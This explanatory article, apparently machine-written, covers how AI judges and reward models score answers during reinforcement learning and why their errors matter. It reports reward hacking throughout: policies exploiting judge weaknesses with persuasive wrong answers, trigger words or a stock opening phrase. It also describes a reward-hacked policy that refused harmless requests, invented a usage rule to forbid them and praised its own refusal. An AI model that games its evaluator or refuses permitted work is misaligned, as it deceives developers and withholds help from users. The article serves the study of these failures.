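# Training accurate AI judges: one learned reward, separate criteria, or repeated improvement of the judge

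## How a judge supplies the reward in training

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model, now called the policy, produces answers, receives a number called the reward for each one, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that earned high rewards. A short program can compute the reward for some tasks, but for many others nobody knows how to write one, so developers have a second model, the judge, read and score the policy's answers. The policy then trains on any errors in those scores.

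### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

An arithmetic problem has a known answer, so a program can set the reward. If the question is 17 × 24, the program compares the policy's final line with 408 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Code can be checked in much the same way, with a unit test that runs the policy's function on an input whose correct output the programmer already knows. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a typical recipe for mathematics, in which the reward depends only on correctness and not on formatting.

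Suppose a patient writes to a chatbot about chest tightness that comes and goes. A good reply asks the right questions, makes clear how urgent the problem is, and does not overwhelm the patient with rare diseases. Two experienced doctors could rank the same pair of replies differently. Even the eventual diagnosis, if anyone learns it, only partly settles which reply was better, because a careless reply can be right by luck.

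Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, place tasks like these on a spectrum from crisp tasks, which have clear evaluation criteria and correct answers that experts reliably agree on, to fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy. For example, people can tell at once whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Problems arise with the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement of the output is systematically flawed.

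Philosophy has some of the clearest examples of fuzzy tasks. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that have no accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short position texts. Experts rated each critique for qualities such as clarity and correctness, and then overall, on a scale from 0 to 1.

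One of the position texts presents an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Three raters gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to a critique based on the objection that the first premise already contains an "ought". That objection fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a critique based on the objection that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. So experts can sometimes agree closely on how good an argument is even when the question behind it is unresolved. This case is hand-picked, and Cooper and colleagues grant that their ratings are still somewhat subjective, but a judge for fuzzy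 tasks depends on this kind of agreement.

### Why developers learn the reward

Researchers were learning rewards from human judgement before chatbots made the method well known. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on a reward that a neural network had learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Leike, Krueger and colleagues developed the approach into a general research direction that separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it (*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Human labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from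 the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Cost is one reason not to have people score everything. Reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of a policy's experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. With a learned reward, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment.

As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, the method also assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, people who could never do a backflip can still recognise one. Leike and colleagues note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the bare answer may be no easier than finding it, but the assumption holds again if the answer must include an explanation.

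### Three forms of judge

The simplest judge outputs only a number. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert describes the usual way to build one, which is to attach a small layer to a language model's internal state at the end of the answer and read off a single value. A judge that gives one overall score like this, usually after learning from comparisons between answers, is called a single reward model. InstructGPT's judge had 6 billion parameters while its largest policy had 175 billion, partly because training a judge that large could be unstable.

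A second kind of judge reasons in words before it scores. The easiest way to get one is to prompt an existing language model to explain the merits of two answers and then choose one or declare a tie, but a judge can also be trained to reason. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to think first and then give a whole number from 0 to 9. Their 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per verdict at its highest effort setting. They used the judge's expected score as the reward, so a judge that put 60% of its probability on 7 and 40% on 8 gave a reward of 7.4. Reasoning takes a lot of computing power because the judge has to think about every answer the policy produces. Liu and colleagues ran the policy on four machines and needed another four for the judge.

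Both kinds normally give a holistic judgement, one verdict on the whole answer. The remaining form uses a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. For the patient with chest tightness, the criteria might be that the reply asks how long each episode lasts, explains when to call an ambulance, and does not present a guess as a diagnosis. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes the evaluator, which scores each criterion separately, from the aggregation step, which combines those scores into one reward, most simply by a weighted sum. The evaluator can be any model, including one that reasons, so a rubric changes what the judge assesses more than how the judge is built. Some developers use one fixed list of principles for every prompt, and others have a model write a new rubric for each.

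### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it hard to say whether a reply deserves 6.5 or 7. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they prefer. Reinforcement learning needs numbers, however, and the standard bridge from comparisons to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, and simplifying gives:

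P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

To train the judge, developers give it pairs of answers for which a person has already chosen the one they prefer. For each pair, they use the formula to compute the probability that the judge's current scores assign to the person's choice, and take the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. If the judge scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if the person preferred B. In the second case the adjustment is larger, and it lowers A's score relative to B's. Over many thousands of pairs, the judge learns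 which features of an answer are associated with being chosen.

Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons from each labeller by asking for a ranking of four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but these pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together as if they were independent, the judge overfitted after a single pass over the data, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training.

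The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%, so a score of 2.0 alone doesn't show whether an answer is good. The formula also assumes that people's choices reflect a single scale, with some noise. Lambert calls it a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. People sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, but under the unadjusted formula the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in scores grows.

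### From scores to a changed policy

Once the judge is ready, its rewards can be used to train the policy. InstructGPT's training method needed another large network to estimate the expected reward, so that the policy could learn from results above or below that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources because it drops the extra network and estimates the expected reward from a group of answers to the same question.

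Suppose the policy writes four replies to the patient with chest tightness, and the judge scores each on a scale from 0 to 9. The scores average 5, and their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is 2.24.

| Reply | Judge's score | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +3 | +1.34 |
| B | 6 | +1 | +0.45 |
| C | 4 | −1 | −0.45 |
| D | 2 | −3 | −1.34 |

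The last column is the advantage. The training step makes the tokens of replies A and B more likely on similar questions, and those of C and D less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage, so even a good sentence in reply D becomes less likely. A limit on the size of each update stops one group from moving the policy too far. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to guard against overoptimisation, which is training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the judge's score keeps rising. In practice the groups are often larger. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and Liu and colleagues used eight.

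Subtracting the group average suits judges that learned from comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero point of their scale undefined and the subtraction removes it. A judge can therefore rate every reply one point too high without harm, but overrating one kind of reply does harm because it raises those replies relative to the rest of their group.

When every answer in a group receives the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. With an answer key, this happens whenever the answers are all right or all wrong, so *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. A judge that gives finely graded scores produces fewer ties, and Liu and colleagues used expected scores to get sharper distinctions. They also tried a judge that only compares pairs, and rewarded each answer by its share of wins against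 the rest of its group. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and training took about six times as long.

### Static accuracy and usefulness in training

Before using a judge, developers normally test how often it agrees with reference labels, from people or from a stronger model, on a fixed set of answers. This agreement rate is the judge's static accuracy, measured while no policy is training against the judge. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained judges on some labellers' choices and tested them on the choices of others. The judges predicted 69.6% of those choices correctly, close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other. Static tests can also expose individual mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.9 for strength, where the human raters had given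 between 0 and 0.1.

A judge is useful as a training target if a policy that trains on its scores gets better at the task. Liu and colleagues found that a judge's static accuracy can be a poor guide to this. They trained smaller judges to imitate the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard and did not score the policy during training. On 738 test examples, a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning reached an agreement of 87.82 with the gold standard, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.94, so choosing by static accuracy would have meant choosing the larger judge.

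The order of the two judges reversed in training. Policies trained on the 14-billion-parameter judge's scores came to receive nearly the maximum score from it, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Policies trained with the small reasoning judge kept improving on the gold-standard judge's scores. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.72, but the policies trained on its scores still ended up reward hacking.

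Liu and colleagues read the best-scoring policy's outputs and found that it refused harmless requests, invented a usage rule that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal. The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a judge's static accuracy does not predict what happens in training, but it provides no evidence that training with the small reasoning judge produced better answers.

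This is partly because other models wrote the test answers before training began, whereas the policy keeps producing new ones, and GRPO makes the answers that the judge overrates more likely. A judge that is right about 95 test answers in 100 can still be a bad target if the policy learns to write answers like the other five. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may not be good enough for a policy that has since changed, and tried retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers mixed with 10% of older data.

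Researchers differ over how to build a judge that stays reliable under this pressure. Some propose learning a single overall reward from data, so that nobody has to define quality in advance. Others propose splitting quality into criteria narrow enough for a model to check one at a time, then combining the verdicts. A third proposal is to improve the judge in rounds so that its standards change as the policy's answers do, as with the self-evolving rubrics in Shan and Shao's survey.

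## Why accurate judges are hard to build

All three proposals depend on a model that can read an answer and score it correctly, and current models often fail at this even when no policy is training on their scores. These failures have different causes and so need different remedies. A more capable model may solve a maths problem that an earlier model couldn't, but it can't resolve a disagreement between competent doctors who want different things.

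### Competent raters disagree

Most labels for fuzzy tasks come from people, and disagreement between people limits how accurate a judge can appear. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If each labeller independently picks the more popular answer with probability q, two labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.726 when q is about 0.84. A perfect judge that always picked the more popular answer would therefore score only about 84% against a single labeller's choices. The maximum score is even lower if some pairs are more contentious than others.

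Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond chance, so two raters who agree on 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, have a κ of 0.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited eight judges on four datasets and, for two of the datasets, estimated human agreement as a ceiling for the judges. On PandaLM, a broad set of answer comparisons, human κ was 0.920 and the best judge reached 0.753, so judges still had room to improve. The audit had excluded pairs that most annotators called a tie, which probably inflated human agreement. On 200 technical questions and answers graded on three levels, human κ was 0.562 and the best judge reached 0.620.

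A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, because it may match the consensus more closely than any one rater does. Past that point, researchers can't tell from the labels whether a remaining disagreement is the judge's mistake or the rater's. Collecting more labels per answer helps if raters disagree through carelessness, but if they apply different standards, as experts on philosophical arguments sometimes do, it only gives a more precise measure of the disagreement.

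### Judging can require solving

Learned rewards rest on the assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2025) tested this with questions that have known answers, so rater disagreement doesn't affect the labels.

One question is about how much information a noisy channel can carry when its output power is limited. Both candidate answers use the right formula, but one puts the output power where the signal power belongs and gets 0.79 bits. The other first subtracts the noise power from the output power and gets the correct answer, 0.5 bits. Because the two answers look much alike, a judge that can't do this step itself has little basis for choosing between them.

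Tan and colleagues built such pairs from questions in college-level exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and coding contests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, checked the answers automatically, and kept only the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair contains one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so style reveals less about which is right. A second model helped screen out answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting. This produced 350 pairs.

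The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and fails the pair if its two verdicts conflict. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the score for random guessing, which is correct for a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer after the swap. A judge that guessed again at random after the swap would pass only 25% of pairs.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that made it write its own answer first. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9% at its highest effort setting and 70.6% at its lowest. Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the same questions directly. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of questions the model solved, and the second is the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

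| Model | All questions | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 / 56.9 | 63.3 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

Overall, three of the four models judged answers about as accurately as they solved problems, even though a judge only has to pick the correct answer from two. Every model was better at judging than solving in maths but worse in coding, perhaps because a small bug is easy to miss in someone else's program. There are only 42 coding pairs, so each one changes a score by more than two percentage points, but most of the gaps between judging and solving are far larger.

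Scores have risen since then. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.2% for a judge built on an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and 80.0% for a single reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page still lists the test as not saturated.

Better evidence on the closed frontier models of 2026 comes from a related task, finding the flawed steps in a piece of reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) scored models on Hard2Verify with balanced F1, which rewards both catching flawed steps and accepting sound ones. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5.

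### Harder tasks make verdicts depend on order

A judge that knows which answer is better should choose it whether it comes first or second. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 judges did so in *J4R* (Judge for Reasoning). The judges were much less consistent on JudgeBench than on three sets of easier comparisons covering summaries, long answers, and helpful and harmless chat.

Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges are guessing. A judge that can't tell which answer is right has to choose on some other basis, and the order of the answers is one of the few available. A strong preference for the first answer would also produce reversals, but a fixed preference alone wouldn't explain why the same judges reverse themselves more on harder material. The benchmarks differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

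The usual remedy is to train the judge on both orders of each pair, as two separate examples. Xu and colleagues instead changed GRPO to link the two orders. For each pair, the judge writes 32 verdicts, 16 for each order. Suppose it always picks the first answer. All 16 verdicts are right when the better answer comes first, and all 16 are wrong when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate groups, and the rewards within each group are identical, so the judge learns nothing from them.

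The new method, EIS-GRPO, also pools the 32 verdicts. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the pooled average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right verdict therefore gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1, so training now pushes the judge away from following the order. The method adds this pooled advantage to the ordinary one computed within each order. Both parts seem necessary, because training on the pooled part alone left accuracy on JudgeBench unchanged.

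Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge this way on 10,000 pairs. They count a verdict as accurate only if it is right in both orders, so their consistency figure minus their accuracy figure is the share of pairs the judge got wrong both times.

| Result on JudgeBench | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 49.1% | 56.9% |
| Wrong in both orders | 19.7% | 24.3% |
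| Verdict changed with the order | 31.1% | 18.9% |

More correct verdicts accounted for about five-eighths of the fall in reversals, and more consistent mistakes accounted for the rest. So the method made the judge more accurate, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Ordinary GRPO, trained on both orders as separate examples, reached only 51.7% accuracy and took twice as long to train. The new judge's accuracy on helpful and harmless chat fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its specialising in reasoning.

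### Length, fluency and position

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as the order and length of the answers. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax's M2 series on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges about which one follows the instruction. When they swapped the order of the answers, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. When they padded answers with a fixed piece of harmless text, their measure of verbosity bias was 54.7% for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 13% for the MiniMax judges.

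The more accurate of the eight judges tended to have fewer reversals (a correlation of −0.96). This result comes from one dataset and two model families, but it fits the JudgeBench results, since a judge that can assess the content has less need of other cues.

Some of the preference for length may come from people. Tan and colleagues point out that human raters facing a hard question may favour the answer that is longer or seems more plausible, and a judge trained on their choices can learn the same habit. Length is a poor guide on hard questions. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rule based on length alone picked the right answer in only 46.7% of JudgeBench pairs.

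Fluency can mislead judges in the same way. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) found that judges of answers about images consistently preferred a well-organised but faulty chain of reasoning to a short direct answer. The judges were also much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when both came from the same model and were similar in length and style.

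Changing only the spacing of a text can change a judge's score. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers without changing their quality and checked whether four judges gave them the same scores. Extra blank lines, spaces and indentation generally made the judges less consistent than paraphrasing did. However, they used only 10 to 16 items per benchmark, so one item can move a judge's result by up to 10 points, and the exact ranking of judges means little.

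Some of these biases are more dangerous in training than others. A developer can correct for position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, and the policy has no control over the order. But training can change the length and style of the policy's answers, so the policy can learn to exploit a judge that gives too much weight to either.

### The answers change after the judge has learned

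A judge learns from answers written by the models available when it was trained. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how judges handle answers from newer models. They used olympiad-style maths problems with known answers and divided the models that answered them into two groups. The older group, which included Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The newer group, which included Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, solved 42% to 50%. As in JudgeBench, they paired one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

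Singh and colleagues trained three base models with three training methods, producing nine judges trained on older models' answers and nine trained on newer models' answers. All nine judges trained on the older answers did worse on the newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This drop could just mean that better models' mistakes are harder to spot, so Singh and colleagues tested both sets of judges on the same newer answers. The judges trained on newer answers did better in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data was at least part of the problem.

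Judges trained on new answers lost little accuracy on older models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those older answers. In a smaller test with one training method, updating an existing judge on new answers also reduced the loss of accuracy on newer models' answers for all three base models.

New questions were a bigger problem. Singh and colleagues compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to training questions with their accuracy on answers to unseen questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. The largest of the three base models had some of the largest drops. These results suggest that the judges had partly learned the solutions to particular problems rather than a general ability to check reasoning.

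The study covers switches from one model to another, but during reinforcement learning a policy changes gradually and in response to the judge's own scores. The losses in the study therefore indicate what happens when answers change for reasons unrelated to those scores.

### Why adding judges often helps little

If one judge makes mistakes, a developer could ask several and take a majority vote. This works well if their errors are independent. For example, if each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority vote is right 78.4% of the time with three judges and 83.7% with five.

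Real judges tend to fail on the same answers. Yang and colleagues describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. In their model, each pair of answers has its own probability that a judge gets it right, and a higher ρ pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1. If the probability is close to 0, asking again mostly produces the same wrong verdict. The table shows the results of their formula for judges with 70% accuracy.

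| Number of judges | Majority right if ρ = 0 | Majority right if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |

When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, they found correlations between samples of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. With the smallest Qwen3 judge, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge alone is a poor test of voting because it is wrong more often than right, so independent votes would have lowered its accuracy. The results across all the repeated-sample juries are stronger evidence. Predictions that assumed independence missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that included the measured correlation. Juries that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would have been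 if their votes were independent.

Voting can still remove random errors. Xu and colleagues took repeated samples from their 7-billion-parameter judge, and its JudgeBench accuracy rose from 56.9% with one sample to 64.1% with nine. With 30 samples it reached only 64.9%, presumably because the samples shared most of the remaining errors. Xu and colleagues sampled with more randomness than Yang and colleagues did, and they used pairs where a single reversal counts as a failure, so voting had more random error to remove. *Reasoning Jury* found that combining models helped mostly by catching flawed steps that a single judge had missed. Developers therefore need extra judges that make different mistakes from the first.

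### Are stronger models better judges?

Much of the evidence suggests that this problem will shrink as models improve. Reasoning models scored much higher than GPT-4o on JudgeBench, and the more accurate judges in the audit were less biased. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) found that model size matters more for judging than for classification. In two model families, judges with 9 billion parameters had average agreement scores of 0.18 and 0.14, compared with 0.45 and 0.43 for versions with 27 billion. These scores measure agreement with a stronger AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rather than with people.

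Strong judges can also come fairly close to expert judgment in a specialised field. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), agreement with legal experts was κ = 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.715 for GPT-5.4. The benchmark's developers chose GPT-5.4 anyway, because it wrongly passed answers about as often as it wrongly failed them, whereas Gemini's wrongful fails were about three times as common as its wrongful passes.

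More capable models are not always better judges. *RankJudge* (2026) rated 21 judges on multi-turn conversations, using a scale like the one for chess players. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 1959, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1510, below the much cheaper open model Gemma 4 31B at 1695. Opus 4.7 wrote only about 549 tokens per match, compared with Gemini's 1723, so too little reasoning may explain part of the gap. More reasoning doesn't reliably help, though, since many middling judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

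A judge's size can also matter less than its training. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Qwen3 scored 61.1% on JudgeBench with 8 billion parameters and 61.5% with 32 billion, while a trained reward model with 8 billion scored 76.4%. Yang and colleagues found a statistically reliable gain from size only between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and only on two of their four datasets. They found no reliable gain from any MiniMax release to the next.

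Judging also gets harder as the policy gets stronger. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Other models lost about 1 to 7 points, so Claude's answers were harder to judge in general, but especially for Claude. This is partly because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that the answering model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. But reinforcement learning has a similar bias, because a policy can learn to be more correct only from questions where some of its answers are right and others are wrong. A judge no stronger than the policy is therefore likely to be least accurate on the questions that matter most for training.

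## How a judge's errors pass into a model's reasoning

How much a judge's mistakes harm training depends on their pattern as well as their rate. A judge that accepts one wrong answer in five at random still pushes the policy towards right answers. A judge with fewer errors can do more harm if those errors favour something the policy can learn to do, because the policy may then do it in most of its answers.

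### Random errors slow learning

Suppose a judge only accepts or rejects, and every answer is either right or wrong. The judge accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. If a share p of the policy's answers are right, the expected reward is:

p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + p(t − f)

With t at 90% and f at 20%, the expected reward is 0.235 when 5% of answers are right, 0.55 when half are, and 0.9 when all are. It rises with the share of right answers whenever t is greater than f, so training favours right answers despite the judge's many mistakes. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant f and leaves t − f as the strength of the signal. If t equals f, the expected reward is the same for right and wrong answers, and if t is below f, training favours wrong answers.

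In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of judges' errors, mostly in maths and coding, where researchers know the right answers and can measure the harm these errors do. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

Policies can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy started at 4.8% on a set of maths problems. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards and 72.0% when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. That reversal makes t 60% and f 40%, so the signal, t − f, had only a fifth of its full strength. When they reversed 50%, t − f was zero and the policy learned nothing.

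However, the formula doesn't account for all the harm that judging errors cause. A Llama policy in the same study collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed. In a coding experiment, wrong acceptances also did more harm than wrong rejections. With t − f fixed at 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. Random error can also lower the final result if training stops after a fixed number of steps, before the policy has caught up.

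### Errors that the policy can learn to repeat

The formula treats f as a constant, but wrong answers differ, and training changes which ones the policy writes. Suppose the policy begins with three kinds of answer:

- 5% are right, and the judge accepts 90% of these.
- 94.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the judge accepts 20% of these.
- 0.1% are wrong but persuasive, and the judge accepts 99% of these.

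In each round, training keeps answers in proportion to how often the judge accepts them. After the first round, the three kinds of answer have weights of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, 94.9 × 0.2 = 18.98 and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. Dividing 4.5 by the total, 23.58, gives right answers a share of 19.1%. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

| Round | Right | Ordinary wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Accepted by the judge |
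|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 94.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 47.8% | 1.2% | 56.7% |
| 6 | 96.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 88.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 91.1% |
| 41 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 94.5% |
| 80 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

The share of correct answers peaks at round 6, falls to half around round 41 and is about 2% by round 80. The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

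Right answers become more common at first because they replace ordinary wrong answers. Once those are gone, right answers lose share to persuasive answers, which grow relative to them by a factor of 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1 each round. Right answers start with a lead of 50 to 1, and 1.1^41 is about 50, so the two are equally common after about 41 rounds. Making persuasive answers a thousand times rarer at the start would only delay this to about round 114.

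The judge never changes in this example, but f does, because it is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently writes. It rises from 20% at the start to 80% after round 5 and 94% after round 6. At that point f has passed t, and the share of right answers begins to fall.

A static test on the policy's first answers would have missed the problem, because this judge assesses 80% of them correctly and a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one persuasive wrong answer. A judge that made random errors, accepting 60% of right answers and 40% of all wrong ones, would be much less accurate. Yet it would bring the policy to 99% right answers in 19 rounds.

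In real training, a policy may never happen to write the persuasive kind of answer, in which case it can't learn to write it more often. But a policy can also generalise from one successful trick to many similar ones, which the example leaves out.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested planted errors of this kind on arithmetic tasks. Policies trained with a correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy produced such answers at first and how much extra reward they brought.

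The "python" error stopped being worth exploiting when it worked only half the time. When it worked 80% of the time, a Qwen policy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. This fits the example, where persuasive answers spread only if the judge accepts them more often than correct ones. An exploit that works 80% of the time earns more reward than honest attempts for a policy that is usually wrong, but less for one that could be right 85% of the time.

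Some systematic errors stay harmless because the policy can't use them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a real set of coding tests that accept some incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and they didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

Judges that are language models seem easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that found its judge would accept a stock opening phrase with no solution after it, and 94% of the policy's outputs became that phrase. In another experiment, ten training runs used the same policy and the same judge, which gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of the runs collapsed, so whether the policy found the judge's weakness depended partly on chance.

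### What happens to the reasoning

A judge that checks only the final answer accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, the bad steps become more likely along with the good ones. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the policy had to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the output labelled the examples correctly. Policies learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

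A judge's errors can still pass into a model's reasoning when the judge scores each step. When researchers trained a model with a judge that scored each step of the model's reasoning, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the model's answers. Much of what the model had learned was therefore a way of writing that the judge scored highly.

The rate of wrong acceptances can also rise as answers improve, as it did in the worked example. One judge that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, so f rose from 32% to 83%. This measurement compared different models, not one policy during training, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured the effect during reinforcement learning.

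Static accuracy gives a rough idea of whether training will improve or worsen a policy. In one of the studies, judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But accuracy can't show whether the policy can produce outputs that trigger the judge's remaining errors. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

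### Measuring the rise and fall

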